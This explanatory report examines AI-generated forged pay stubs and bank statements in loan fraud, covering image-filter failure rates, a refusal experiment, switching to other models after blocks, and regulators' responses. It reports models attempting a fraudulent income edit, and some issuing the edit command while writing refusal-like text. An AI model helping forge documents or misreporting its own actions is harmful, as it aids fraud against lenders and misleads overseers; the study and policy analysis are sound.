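Account monitoring has caught people who forge documents, but the known cases involve scams on individuals, not fraud against lenders. OpenAI describes a network that used the company's tools to run fake dating profiles, pose as investment experts and police, and generate images of forged passports, legal notices and stock purchase confirmations. The network tried to persuade people to send it money. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports bans on accounts tied to similar networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

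A scam network is easier to spot than Joan would be because it sends many messages from several accounts, and the messages follow a pattern. Joan would make a single request about a pay stub, perhaps among ordinary questions about recipes and car insurance.

### How often the filters fail

OpenAI publishes error rates for its image filters, but none for forged documents. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests using prompts that the company designed to produce forbidden images. The filters caught 96.1 percent of the forbidden images that the model produced in standard mode, but only 87.5 percent in thinking mode. Thinking mode produced fewer forbidden images, so about 99 percent of attempts ended safely in both modes.

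The results for Images 2.5 are more useful because OpenAI divided them into nine categories. With one of the two models it released, 1.09 percent of the test prompts produced a forbidden image that the filters didn't block. The rate was highest, at 2.86 percent, for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the category that would probably include a false pay stub. Of the prompts in that category that didn't end in a safe image, about 22 percent produced a forbidden image that got through, compared with 0.6 percent for sexual content.

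The difference makes sense because a filter can recognise nudity from the picture, but a false pay stub can look the same as a true one. The 22 percent figure is rough, since OpenAI's percentages imply that it comes from about seven images. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for a newer version, Images 2.6, so these rates may no longer describe what users get.

A journalist's experience suggests that the filters were much weaker against forged documents than the overall figures imply. The week after Images 2.0 came out, The Atlantic published *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), whose writer had used the tool to make more than 100 fraudulent images "with little effort", including bank alerts, tax forms, passports and other identity documents. Google's tools also produced fakes, though less convincing ones.

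The article doesn't say how many requests the tools refused, so it gives no failure rate. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's test, in which 99 percent of attempts ended safely. Perhaps the test included few requests for documents, or its automated grader didn't classify the results as violations. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its policies.

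Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, a model that writes text and operates software, responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful requests when developers gave it no further instructions, and to 99.53 percent in Anthropic's own chat app. It refused none of the benign requests in the first setting and 0.34 percent in the second. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than its predecessor and refuses fewer benign ones, and that it acts more safely when users ask it to help commit fraud.

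These results are weak evidence of how models handle requests involving pay stubs. Anthropic's percentages combine 16 policy areas and come from requests that were clearly harmful or clearly benign, while a request to edit a document is often neither. A more relevant finding from Anthropic is that the model accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

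### A test with one pay stub

The most direct evidence comes from an October 2026 experiment by some of the researchers from the underwriter study. In *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to raise the income on a pay stub. They worded the request in three ways, only one of which mentioned a loan, and planned ten trials of each with every model. Five trials gave no usable result, which left 445. The researchers counted a trial as an attempt if the model issued a command to put the higher figure into the file.

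The models attempted the edit in 14.1 percent of the trials that mentioned a loan, and in 33.1 and 66.2 percent of the trials with the other two wordings. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 never attempted it.

When the request mentioned a loan, the models attempted the edit in 14.1 percent of trials on average. This average is a little misleading because all the attempts came from three of the 15 models, which attempted the edit in 21 of their 29 trials. The refusals of the other twelve would therefore be a poor defence against an applicant willing to try several models.

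GPT-6 Astra refused all ten requests that mentioned a loan and attempted the edit in all 20 of the other trials. Those attempts may not be a serious failure, because the file, unlike a real pay stub, was labeled as a test document, and its employer and employee were obviously invented. Astra opened the file in all 20 of those trials and in none of the ten it refused, so these signs that the edit would deceive nobody may be why it attempted the edit.

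In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cited the same label as its reason for going ahead, but in another it refused the identical request. Opus 5.5 noticed the label but still declined, and offered to make a new stub clearly marked as a sample.

The tools in the experiment were simulations that never changed a file, so the results don't show whether any model would have produced a convincing stub. The study also covers only one document and one language. A model that made no attempt in its ten trials could still have a true attempt rate as high as 28 percent. A trial without an attempt was not always a refusal, since the model may have asked a question or run out of turns.

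A model that appears to refuse may still have acted on the request. In five trials, a model issued the editing command but also wrote something that read like a refusal or an apology, such as "I should not have done that." A test that judged models only by their replies could have counted these trials as refusals.

The corresponding author works for Scam.ai, a detection company that stands to gain if AI companies' own controls look weak. But Ren and colleagues avoid ranking the models by their ethics, and they published their logs.

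### The clerk and the forger

A model often can't tell whether a change to a document is fraudulent, because that depends on facts outside the conversation. Suppose the payroll clerk at Joan's dental practice made a mistake on Joan's pay stub and wants to correct it. The clerk could upload the same file as Joan and ask for the same change in the same words. If the model has no other information, any rule it follows will lead it to help both or refuse both.

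People also have honest reasons to make or change such documents. A teacher may want a bank statement for a lesson on budgeting, and a software company needs sample pay stubs to test a program that reads them. An applicant may want to hide an unrelated account number before sending a statement to a lender. A strict filter would block some of these people. OpenAI's users create more than 3 billion images a week, by the company's count in The Next Web, so a filter that wrongly blocked one image in a thousand would block more than 3 million a week.

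A user's explanation of why they want a document is of limited help, because honest users often don't give one and dishonest users can make one up. If a model accepts any plausible explanation, its refusals mainly stop people who admit they are committing fraud.

However, providers could probably refuse some edits without inconveniencing many honest users. Employees have hardly any honest reason to change the pay on a stub that their employer has already issued. If the figure is wrong, they need a corrected stub from payroll, which is what Muse Spark recommended in one trial. Even the payroll clerk would do better to fix the mistake in the payroll software, so that the tax and year-to-date totals change too. Similarly, only the bank should correct the balance on a bank statement.

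Creating a new document is harder to restrict, since small employers may use a chatbot to write pay stubs for their real employees. Instead of refusing, a model can put "sample" across the page, which still gives the teacher and the software company what they need but makes the document hard for Joan to use. The word would annoy a small employer, and a determined forger could remove it with another tool.

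### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would measure both how often a model helps forgers and how often it refuses honest users. A model that refused every request involving a pay stub would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless to a clerk with an authorised correction to make. Ren and colleagues did not test such a correction for comparison, so they can't say whether the three models that never attempted the edit were prudent or overcautious.

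The test would need pairs of requests for the same change to the same kind of document. The context would show that the user intends to deceive a lender in one request and has the authority to make the change in the other. The testers would then vary the wording while keeping the intention fixed, which the October experiment did not do. They would also use real tools and examine the resulting files, because a clumsy forgery is much less useful to a fraudster than a good one.

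The rate of fraud among users matters as much for a model's refusals as it does for a lender's detection software. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a pay stub, and 20 of them intend to deceive a lender. One model refuses 95 percent of the dishonest users and 60 percent of the honest ones. Another refuses 80 percent of the dishonest users and 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Stricter model | More lenient model |
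|---|---|---|
| Dishonest users refused | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Honest users refused | 588 of 980 | 49 of 980 |

The stricter model stops three more forgeries than the lenient one, but it also refuses 539 more honest people. Unless those three forgeries would do a great deal of harm, the lenient model looks like the better choice, particularly if the forgers could get their documents elsewhere.

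Cost is no obstacle to such a test. Ren and colleagues spent $2.66 on theirs, though one with real documents and human graders would cost more. Researchers may also need permission from the companies they want to assess, which could be a bigger problem. OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards. The companies could also run the test themselves and add the results for financial documents to the system cards they already publish.

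### Switching to another tool

A refusal prevents a forgery only if the user doesn't then make it another way. While making the forgeries for AIForge-Doc, Wu and colleagues found by accident that switching to another model can be easy. The filter on one of their two image models, from the company Ideogram, blocked 83 requests, about 17 percent of those meant for it. The researchers sent the 81 distinct edits among the blocked requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which completed them all.

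The filter let through about five out of six requests, though every one was for a false number on a genuine document. Most of those it blocked involved receipts with real Malaysian business addresses and registration numbers, or forms with government content, so it doesn't seem to have been screening for forgery at all. A fraudster could have switched models in the same way.

Switching to another model is sometimes hard. Wu and colleagues considered five other image tools, some of them open-weight, and rejected all five, mainly because they garbled the text or got digits wrong. At that time, a forger whom both commercial services had refused might have struggled to find a good substitute among image models. This protection is unlikely to last, since the open-weight model that Fu and colleagues used could already alter invoices.

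Most of the controls described above can be removed or avoided with open-weight models. Developers can train these models to refuse, but anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A person who runs the model on their own computer also avoids the provider's filters and has no account for the provider to suspend.

Some services exist to sell false documents and have no reason to refuse. Fortune (2024) reported that a journalist used a fake ID from one such service, OnlyFake, to pass the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. Forgers can also use ordinary PDF editors and document templates, which have no refusal mechanism.

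If one model refused to make a fake passport for an organised group, the refusal would probably delay the group by a few hours at most, because such groups already move between tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the groups the company banned increasingly appeared to use several AI models. The 2026 report of the same name adds that they typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other ordinary tools.

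### Whom a refusal might stop

Refusals are most likely to stop people like Joan. She has no forgery skills or criminal contacts, and she may never have thought of her plan as fraud. If a chatbot told her that raising her income on a pay stub was loan fraud and suggested asking for a smaller loan, she might well ask for one. A plain explanation might also stop people from "fixing" an old address on a utility bill.

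Even if Joan weren't persuaded, a refusal would make the forgery more work. She would have to find another model, learn to use editing software or buy a template from a stranger. None of this is very hard, but it might be enough to put her off. An identity thief who plans to apply for 50 loans has more reason to make the effort, because a better tool would help with all of them.

Providers' records could also help after a fraud. If police suspected Joan, her account might show what she uploaded, what she asked for and when, which would be much better evidence than an expert's opinion about fonts. If she had ignored a refusal, it would be hard for her to claim an innocent mistake. But investigators would have to know which provider to ask, which a watermark in the false document could help them find out, and the provider would have to have kept the records. Police are also unlikely to seek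 these records over $9,000.

None of this shows that refusals reduce loan fraud. The clearest evidence would come from a provider tightening its rules on a known date while lenders kept counting false documents. Suppose lenders find 1,000 false pay stubs a month, 100 of which carry the provider's mark, and the number with the mark drops to 20 after the change. If the total falls to 920, the forgers who made the other 80 have probably given up, but if it stays at 1,000, they have probably switched tools. Lenders would also have to account for whether forgeries made with other tools are easier or harder to catch, and compare the results with a period or country in which the rules didn't change.

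A provider could test its refusals by randomly giving some users a bare refusal and others an explanation that the edit could be fraud, then comparing how many in each group tried again with a different request. The experiment would miss anyone who left for another service, so it could make refusals look more effective than they are. Lenders and police could fill part of that gap by asking people who admit to forging a document which tools they used and whether any had refused. They could also record how often a provider's account data helped to solve a case.

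## What have regulators asked of lenders?

Regulators have warned lenders about AI-generated documents but have mostly not changed the rules on what a lender must do with a pay stub or bank statement. Most of the warnings concern identity documents, and few are binding. The EU and India have gone furthest in reducing reliance on copies of documents, again mainly for identity and address. The clearest penalty for trusting payslips was for car loans that an Australian bank made before generative AI could forge payslips well.

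### FinCEN's alert

In November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert about deepfakes, meaning realistic but false pictures, video, audio or text made with AI. American financial firms must report certain suspected crimes to FinCEN, and from 2023 a growing number of reports described suspected deepfakes. The reports often involved identity documents criminals had altered or invented. Some criminals had opened accounts with such documents, then used the accounts to receive the proceeds of other frauds, including loan fraud.

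FinCEN gave no numbers for the increase, some of which may have occurred because staff had learned to look for deepfakes. It asked firms to put a standard phrase in future reports, which should make those reports easier to count, though the request itself may also raise the count.

Suspicious account activity prompted some of the re-reviews in which firms found the fakes, for example when a new account made many rapid transfers or several accounts seemed to act together. Monitoring activity suits deposit accounts, which a criminal has to keep using. It helps lenders less. Joan's bank, for example, would pay out her $9,000 before it had any activity to examine.

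The alert lists nine red flags. They include a photo that looks altered, identity documents that disagree with each other, a device in an unexpected place, and webcam software that could play a recorded video during a live check. None refers to pay stubs or bank statements. FinCEN mentions income only once, elsewhere, where it gives a customer's inability to confirm their source of income as a reason for closer scrutiny. If Joan inflated the income on her pay stub, she would probably raise none of the flags, since the face, licence and phone are all hers.

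FinCEN cautions that no single flag proves fraud. One flag is a suspicious number of technical problems during a video check, but FinCEN doesn't estimate how often this or any other flag would point to an honest customer.

The alert creates no new duty. Under the older reporting duty, a bank that discovered Joan's false pay stub would normally have to report it, because her loan is above the $5,000 threshold.

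FinCEN also noted that leading AI developers had promised controls against misuse, but warned that criminals might evade them and that users could modify open-source tools to avoid them. The later evidence on refusals and open-weight models supports both warnings.

### Later advice

FinCEN does not appear to have issued a similar alert about income documents since then. In July 2026, it issued an alert about fraud against federal student aid (FinCEN, 2026).

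The Federal Reserve's advice is a little more relevant to an ordinary loan application. FedPayments Improvement's *What Is Real?*, part of a Federal Reserve toolkit on synthetic identities, lists utility bills among the documents that criminals can make with AI. The toolkit is voluntary, and the Federal Reserve states that it creates no reporting requirements and implies no liability for losses. It also includes a quiz that asks readers to tell real photos of houses and offices from AI-generated ones, but the hints, such as a blurry bicycle, do little to prepare them to inspect a bank statement.

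New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises many lenders, sent firms a letter on AI and cybersecurity in October 2024. The letter imposed no new requirements and was mostly about criminals who use AI to get into a firm's systems.

NIST, the US standards agency, finished revising its digital identity guidelines in 2025. The guidelines tell identity-checking services to examine submitted images for manipulation and to confirm a person's details with an authoritative or credible source. Federal agencies must follow them for their own online services, but private lenders can choose whether to. The guidelines don't cover proof of income.

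The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, published a report on AI and deepfakes in December 2025. The report suggests confirming a customer's identity with information from independent sources, according to *Combatting AI-Enabled Fraud*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. The task force expects countries to write its formal standards into law, but this report only surveyed threats and possible responses.

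### Does a copy still count as proof?

No major regulator appears to have stopped accepting copies altogether. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, has come closest. Its draft standard would make identity documents a fallback for remote customers. AMLA's *Consultation Paper Draft RTS under Article 28(1)* (2026) explains that an EU regulation directs AMLA to write these standards. They will therefore bind firms once the European Commission adopts them.

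Under the draft, a firm that used the fallback would have to stop the process if it doubted the person's identity. It would also have to keep time-stamped copies for later checking, according to In Principle's *Remote onboarding of new customers*, a law firm's article. Even though copies are trusted less, a firm needs to keep them so that it can re-examine them.

EBF, the European banks' trade body, wants firms to be able to keep their existing methods of remote identification until electronic identity tools are fully available. It also wants banks not to have to verify customers again if they have already established who those customers are. Both requests are reasonable if the existing checks were sound, but some may have relied on photos of documents.

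India's rules already treat a copy of a document as insufficient in some cases. If a customer opens an account remotely without a video call, the Reserve Bank of India's KYC directions require the lender to confirm the current address independently, for example with a letter or a visit. The lender must also check the customer's tax number with the authority that issued it. For video identification, the lender's system must be able to detect attempts to fake a live face. These duties are binding, but they concern identity and address, so a false payslip could still go undetected.

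British firms have a legal reason to keep collecting documents. Treasury-approved industry guidance allows bank statements and utility bills as evidence of address, and a court deciding whether a firm broke the money-laundering regulations must consider whether the firm followed that guidance. The guidance also allows electronic checks, so a firm can do without a bill, though a cautious compliance officer may prefer to have one on file.

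American mortgage rules also give lenders a reason to rely on documents. If a loan meets certain other conditions, the lender can satisfy the verification requirement by following the manual of a body such as Fannie Mae, and these manuals accept pay stubs.

### Australia's warnings

Australian authorities have been unusually active since Commonwealth Bank reported a suspected A$1 billion of fraudulent home loans. Officials told a minister in March 2026 that they saw no obvious gaps in the law, according to a brief the Australian Treasury released under freedom-of-information law (*FOI 4410*, 2026). Under their existing duty to verify a consumer's finances, lenders "cannot just rely on materials provided by borrowers as being correct". A separate standard requires banks to take reasonable steps to verify income and debts for all types of loan.

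The officials were cautious about AI. They knew of its suspected role in the Commonwealth Bank case only from the media, and people in the industry had told them that most false documents still came from "traditional" methods. Tchetchenian (2026) reports in *ASIC says AI-fuelled fraud could have 'chilling effect' on consumers* that by November the head of AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, was saying the agency had "certainly" seen AI in its work on mortgage fraud that year.

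The two accounts are compatible. Officials prepared the March brief within about a month of the first press report, and AUSTRAC had eight more months to investigate. Some fraudsters may also have used AI while most relied on older methods. In the remarks Tchetchenian quotes, AUSTRAC head Brendan Thomas does not estimate how many cases involved AI.

AUSTRAC's main inquiry, Operation Claw, combined data from 10 banks and found potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent loans. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* describes inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs and businesses that nobody could verify, but does not mention AI. The same brokers, accountants and law firms appeared in many applications, a pattern that one bank might not notice in its own files and that checking a single payslip would not reveal.

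AUSTRAC then wrote to 143 lenders and other firms in the mortgage market to urge tighter controls, according to MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud*. The letters were advice, but reporting suspicious matters is a legal duty. AUSTRAC had received about 1,800 reports connected to the investigation.

Parliament has also extended anti-money-laundering duties to some of the people who may vouch for a borrower. Since July 2026, the duties have covered certain services that accountants, lawyers and property professionals provide. This could help, because AUSTRAC suspected in March that third parties, possibly including accountants, had produced the false papers in the Commonwealth Bank case. But an accountant can meet the duty to identify a client without confirming the client's income.

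ASIC, which enforces Australia's consumer lending law, has said less about loan documents. Its open letter on AI in May was mainly about cyberattacks, although Ell's article is headlined *ASIC sounds alarm as AI-driven mortgage fraud accelerates*. ASIC's enforcement priorities for 2027 don't name false loan documents, but they do include misconduct by "professional gatekeepers", which might cover accountants. Martin reports that ASIC also plans to review how lenders oversee brokers and referrers. In a July speech, *The best interests duty*, ASIC commissioner Kirkland reminded licensed firms of their duty to report other licensees they suspect of misconduct.

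### A penalty for trusting payslips

In 2018, the Federal Court of Australia ordered the bank ANZ to pay a A$5 million penalty for relying on payslips alone to check borrowers' incomes. Between 2013 and 2015, ANZ's car-finance business, Esanda, approved 12 loan applications from three brokers after checking income only against what appeared to be a payslip. According to ASIC's *Court finds ANZ breached responsible lending laws*, ANZ knew that payslips were easy to falsify and had reason to doubt information from the brokers.

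*Payslip alone not enough on its own*, a note by the law firm Corrs, explains that ANZ admitted the breaches and made joint submissions with ASIC. The court therefore didn't have to settle a dispute about how much checking is enough.

The court considered what ANZ knew about payslips together with its reasons to doubt the brokers, so the judgment doesn't establish that a lender may never rely on a payslip alone. A lender could hardly claim today not to know that payslips are easy to fake, but it might have no reason to doubt a particular applicant. If Joan applied directly to an Australian bank and nothing looked wrong, that bank would be in a better position than Esanda was. A lender that kept accepting payslips from a broker after AUSTRAC had warned about such arrangements could be in a worse position.

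ASIC held ANZ to its own duty to verify, regardless of the brokers' conduct, and took separate action against the broker businesses.

Some other penalties are less relevant because they concerned who brought in the customers, not whether the bank should have recognised a false document. National Australia Bank paid A$15 million in 2020 and ANZ paid A$10 million in 2023 over programmes in which people without the right licence referred borrowers.

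In July 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the online bank Monzo about £21 million for weak controls against financial crime, including inadequate address checks. Monzo had accepted some customers who gave well-known London landmarks as their address, without requiring a bill as proof.

No regulator seems to have publicly penalised a lender for accepting an AI-generated document. ASIC told a parliamentary committee in March 2026 that it was making "compliance inquiries" with Commonwealth Bank, according to The Adviser's *ASIC confirms it is investigating*. The criminal cases are against alleged fraudsters. *Alleged mortgage fraud network faces fresh criminal charges* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports new charges in November over mortgages that allegedly helped to pay for property and gold.

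### Who bears the loss?

The lender usually loses first, because it has paid out the money. Joan would still owe the $9,000, and her lie could make the debt harder to clear through bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law generally doesn't cancel a debt that someone obtained with a materially false written statement about their finances, provided they meant to deceive and the lender reasonably relied on the statement. If the lender ignored obvious warning signs, its reliance might not count as reasonable.

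The EU's Consumer Credit Directive makes a similar distinction. It stops a lender from cancelling a loan merely because the lender assessed the borrower's creditworthiness incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly falsified information.

How much a lender loses to fraud depends partly on what the borrower wanted. *Mortgage fraud* (Rigby and Shackell, 2026), an article from the law firm MinterEllison, explains that money launderers who buy property may put down a large deposit and repay on time. Fraudsters who take unsecured loans tend to disappear and default. A lender has little financial reason to investigate a borrower who pays on time, even if every payslip was false. That is a good argument for regulation, since laundering mostly harms people other than the lender.

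Brokers can also be liable. Blake Buchanan of the Australian aggregator Specialist Finance Group told Martin that passing a document to a lender "doesn't discharge" the broker's duty to verify it. Whether the broker has to reimburse the lender depends largely on the contract between them, and a small brokerage may not have the money.

When a lender sells a loan, the sale contract usually determines who bears the loss if information in the file is false. American mortgage lenders promise Fannie Mae that the information is accurate, and Fannie Mae can make them buy the loan back if it isn't. A lender that relies on a forged pay stub may therefore have to take back a $300,000 mortgage years later. But Fannie Mae waives part of that promise for income the lender has validated through an approved data service, and so takes on much of the risk itself. This may do more than any of the warnings above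 to encourage lenders to check income at its source.

If the original lender of an American mortgage failed to assess the borrower's ability to repay properly, the borrower can also raise this as a defence against foreclosure by a company that later bought the loan. A borrower who had forged the evidence would get little sympathy when raising this defence.

Victims of identity theft should not have to repay loans that somebody else took out, but clearing their names takes effort. They first have to discover the debt, perhaps when another lender refuses them. American credit bureaus must block the debt from the victim's file within four business days of receiving an identity theft report, proof of identity and some other details. With a synthetic identity, the lender may be the only one to lose money, though the real owner of the Social Security number can also find a stranger's debts attached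 to it.

### Should source checks be compulsory?

Several groups want better access to source data, but none of them, in the accounts cited here, proposes requiring every lender to check income at the source. MPA reports that Australia's major banks have asked the federal Senate for more access to tax-office records. Banking associations also supported data sharing after Operation Claw, according to Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe*. The Australian Treasury described tax data as a "substantial opportunity" to improve lending.

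There is a case for requiring all lenders to make stronger checks. A lender that adds a step to its application may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so even lenders who would like stronger checks may hesitate to go first. A rule for all lenders would remove this problem. It would also cover those who may have little reason to check, because they expect to sell their loans or because their suspicious borrowers always pay on time.

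But the cost of a universal rule would be hard to justify for small loans. The rule would also leave honest applicants who lack suitable records, or don't want to share them, with no other lender to turn to.

Even without a new duty, people can lose access to banking because of suspicion. After Operation Claw, banks dropped some customers. Some were probably involved in fraud, but others may only have used the wrong accountant. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation includes a safeguard that other countries could copy. In Principle says that automated decisions must be subject to meaningful human intervention under the regulation, and that customers can ask for an explanation and challenge the result.

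A narrower duty would make more sense than a universal one. Regulators could require source checks for mortgages, or whenever a lender has a specific reason to doubt a document, and let lenders use other evidence for applicants without records. Requiring checks when a lender has a specific doubt would resemble the reasoning in the ANZ case, but it would miss good forgeries, which give the lender no such reason for doubt.

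A tax office could also avoid some of the loss of privacy by giving only a yes-or-no answer about income, much as the US Social Security Administration does for names and Social Security numbers. If Joan claimed $4,100 a month, the lender could ask whether her reported pay was within 10 percent of that, and the answer would be no. An honest applicant who had just received a large raise would get the same answer, so the lender would still have to let her explain.
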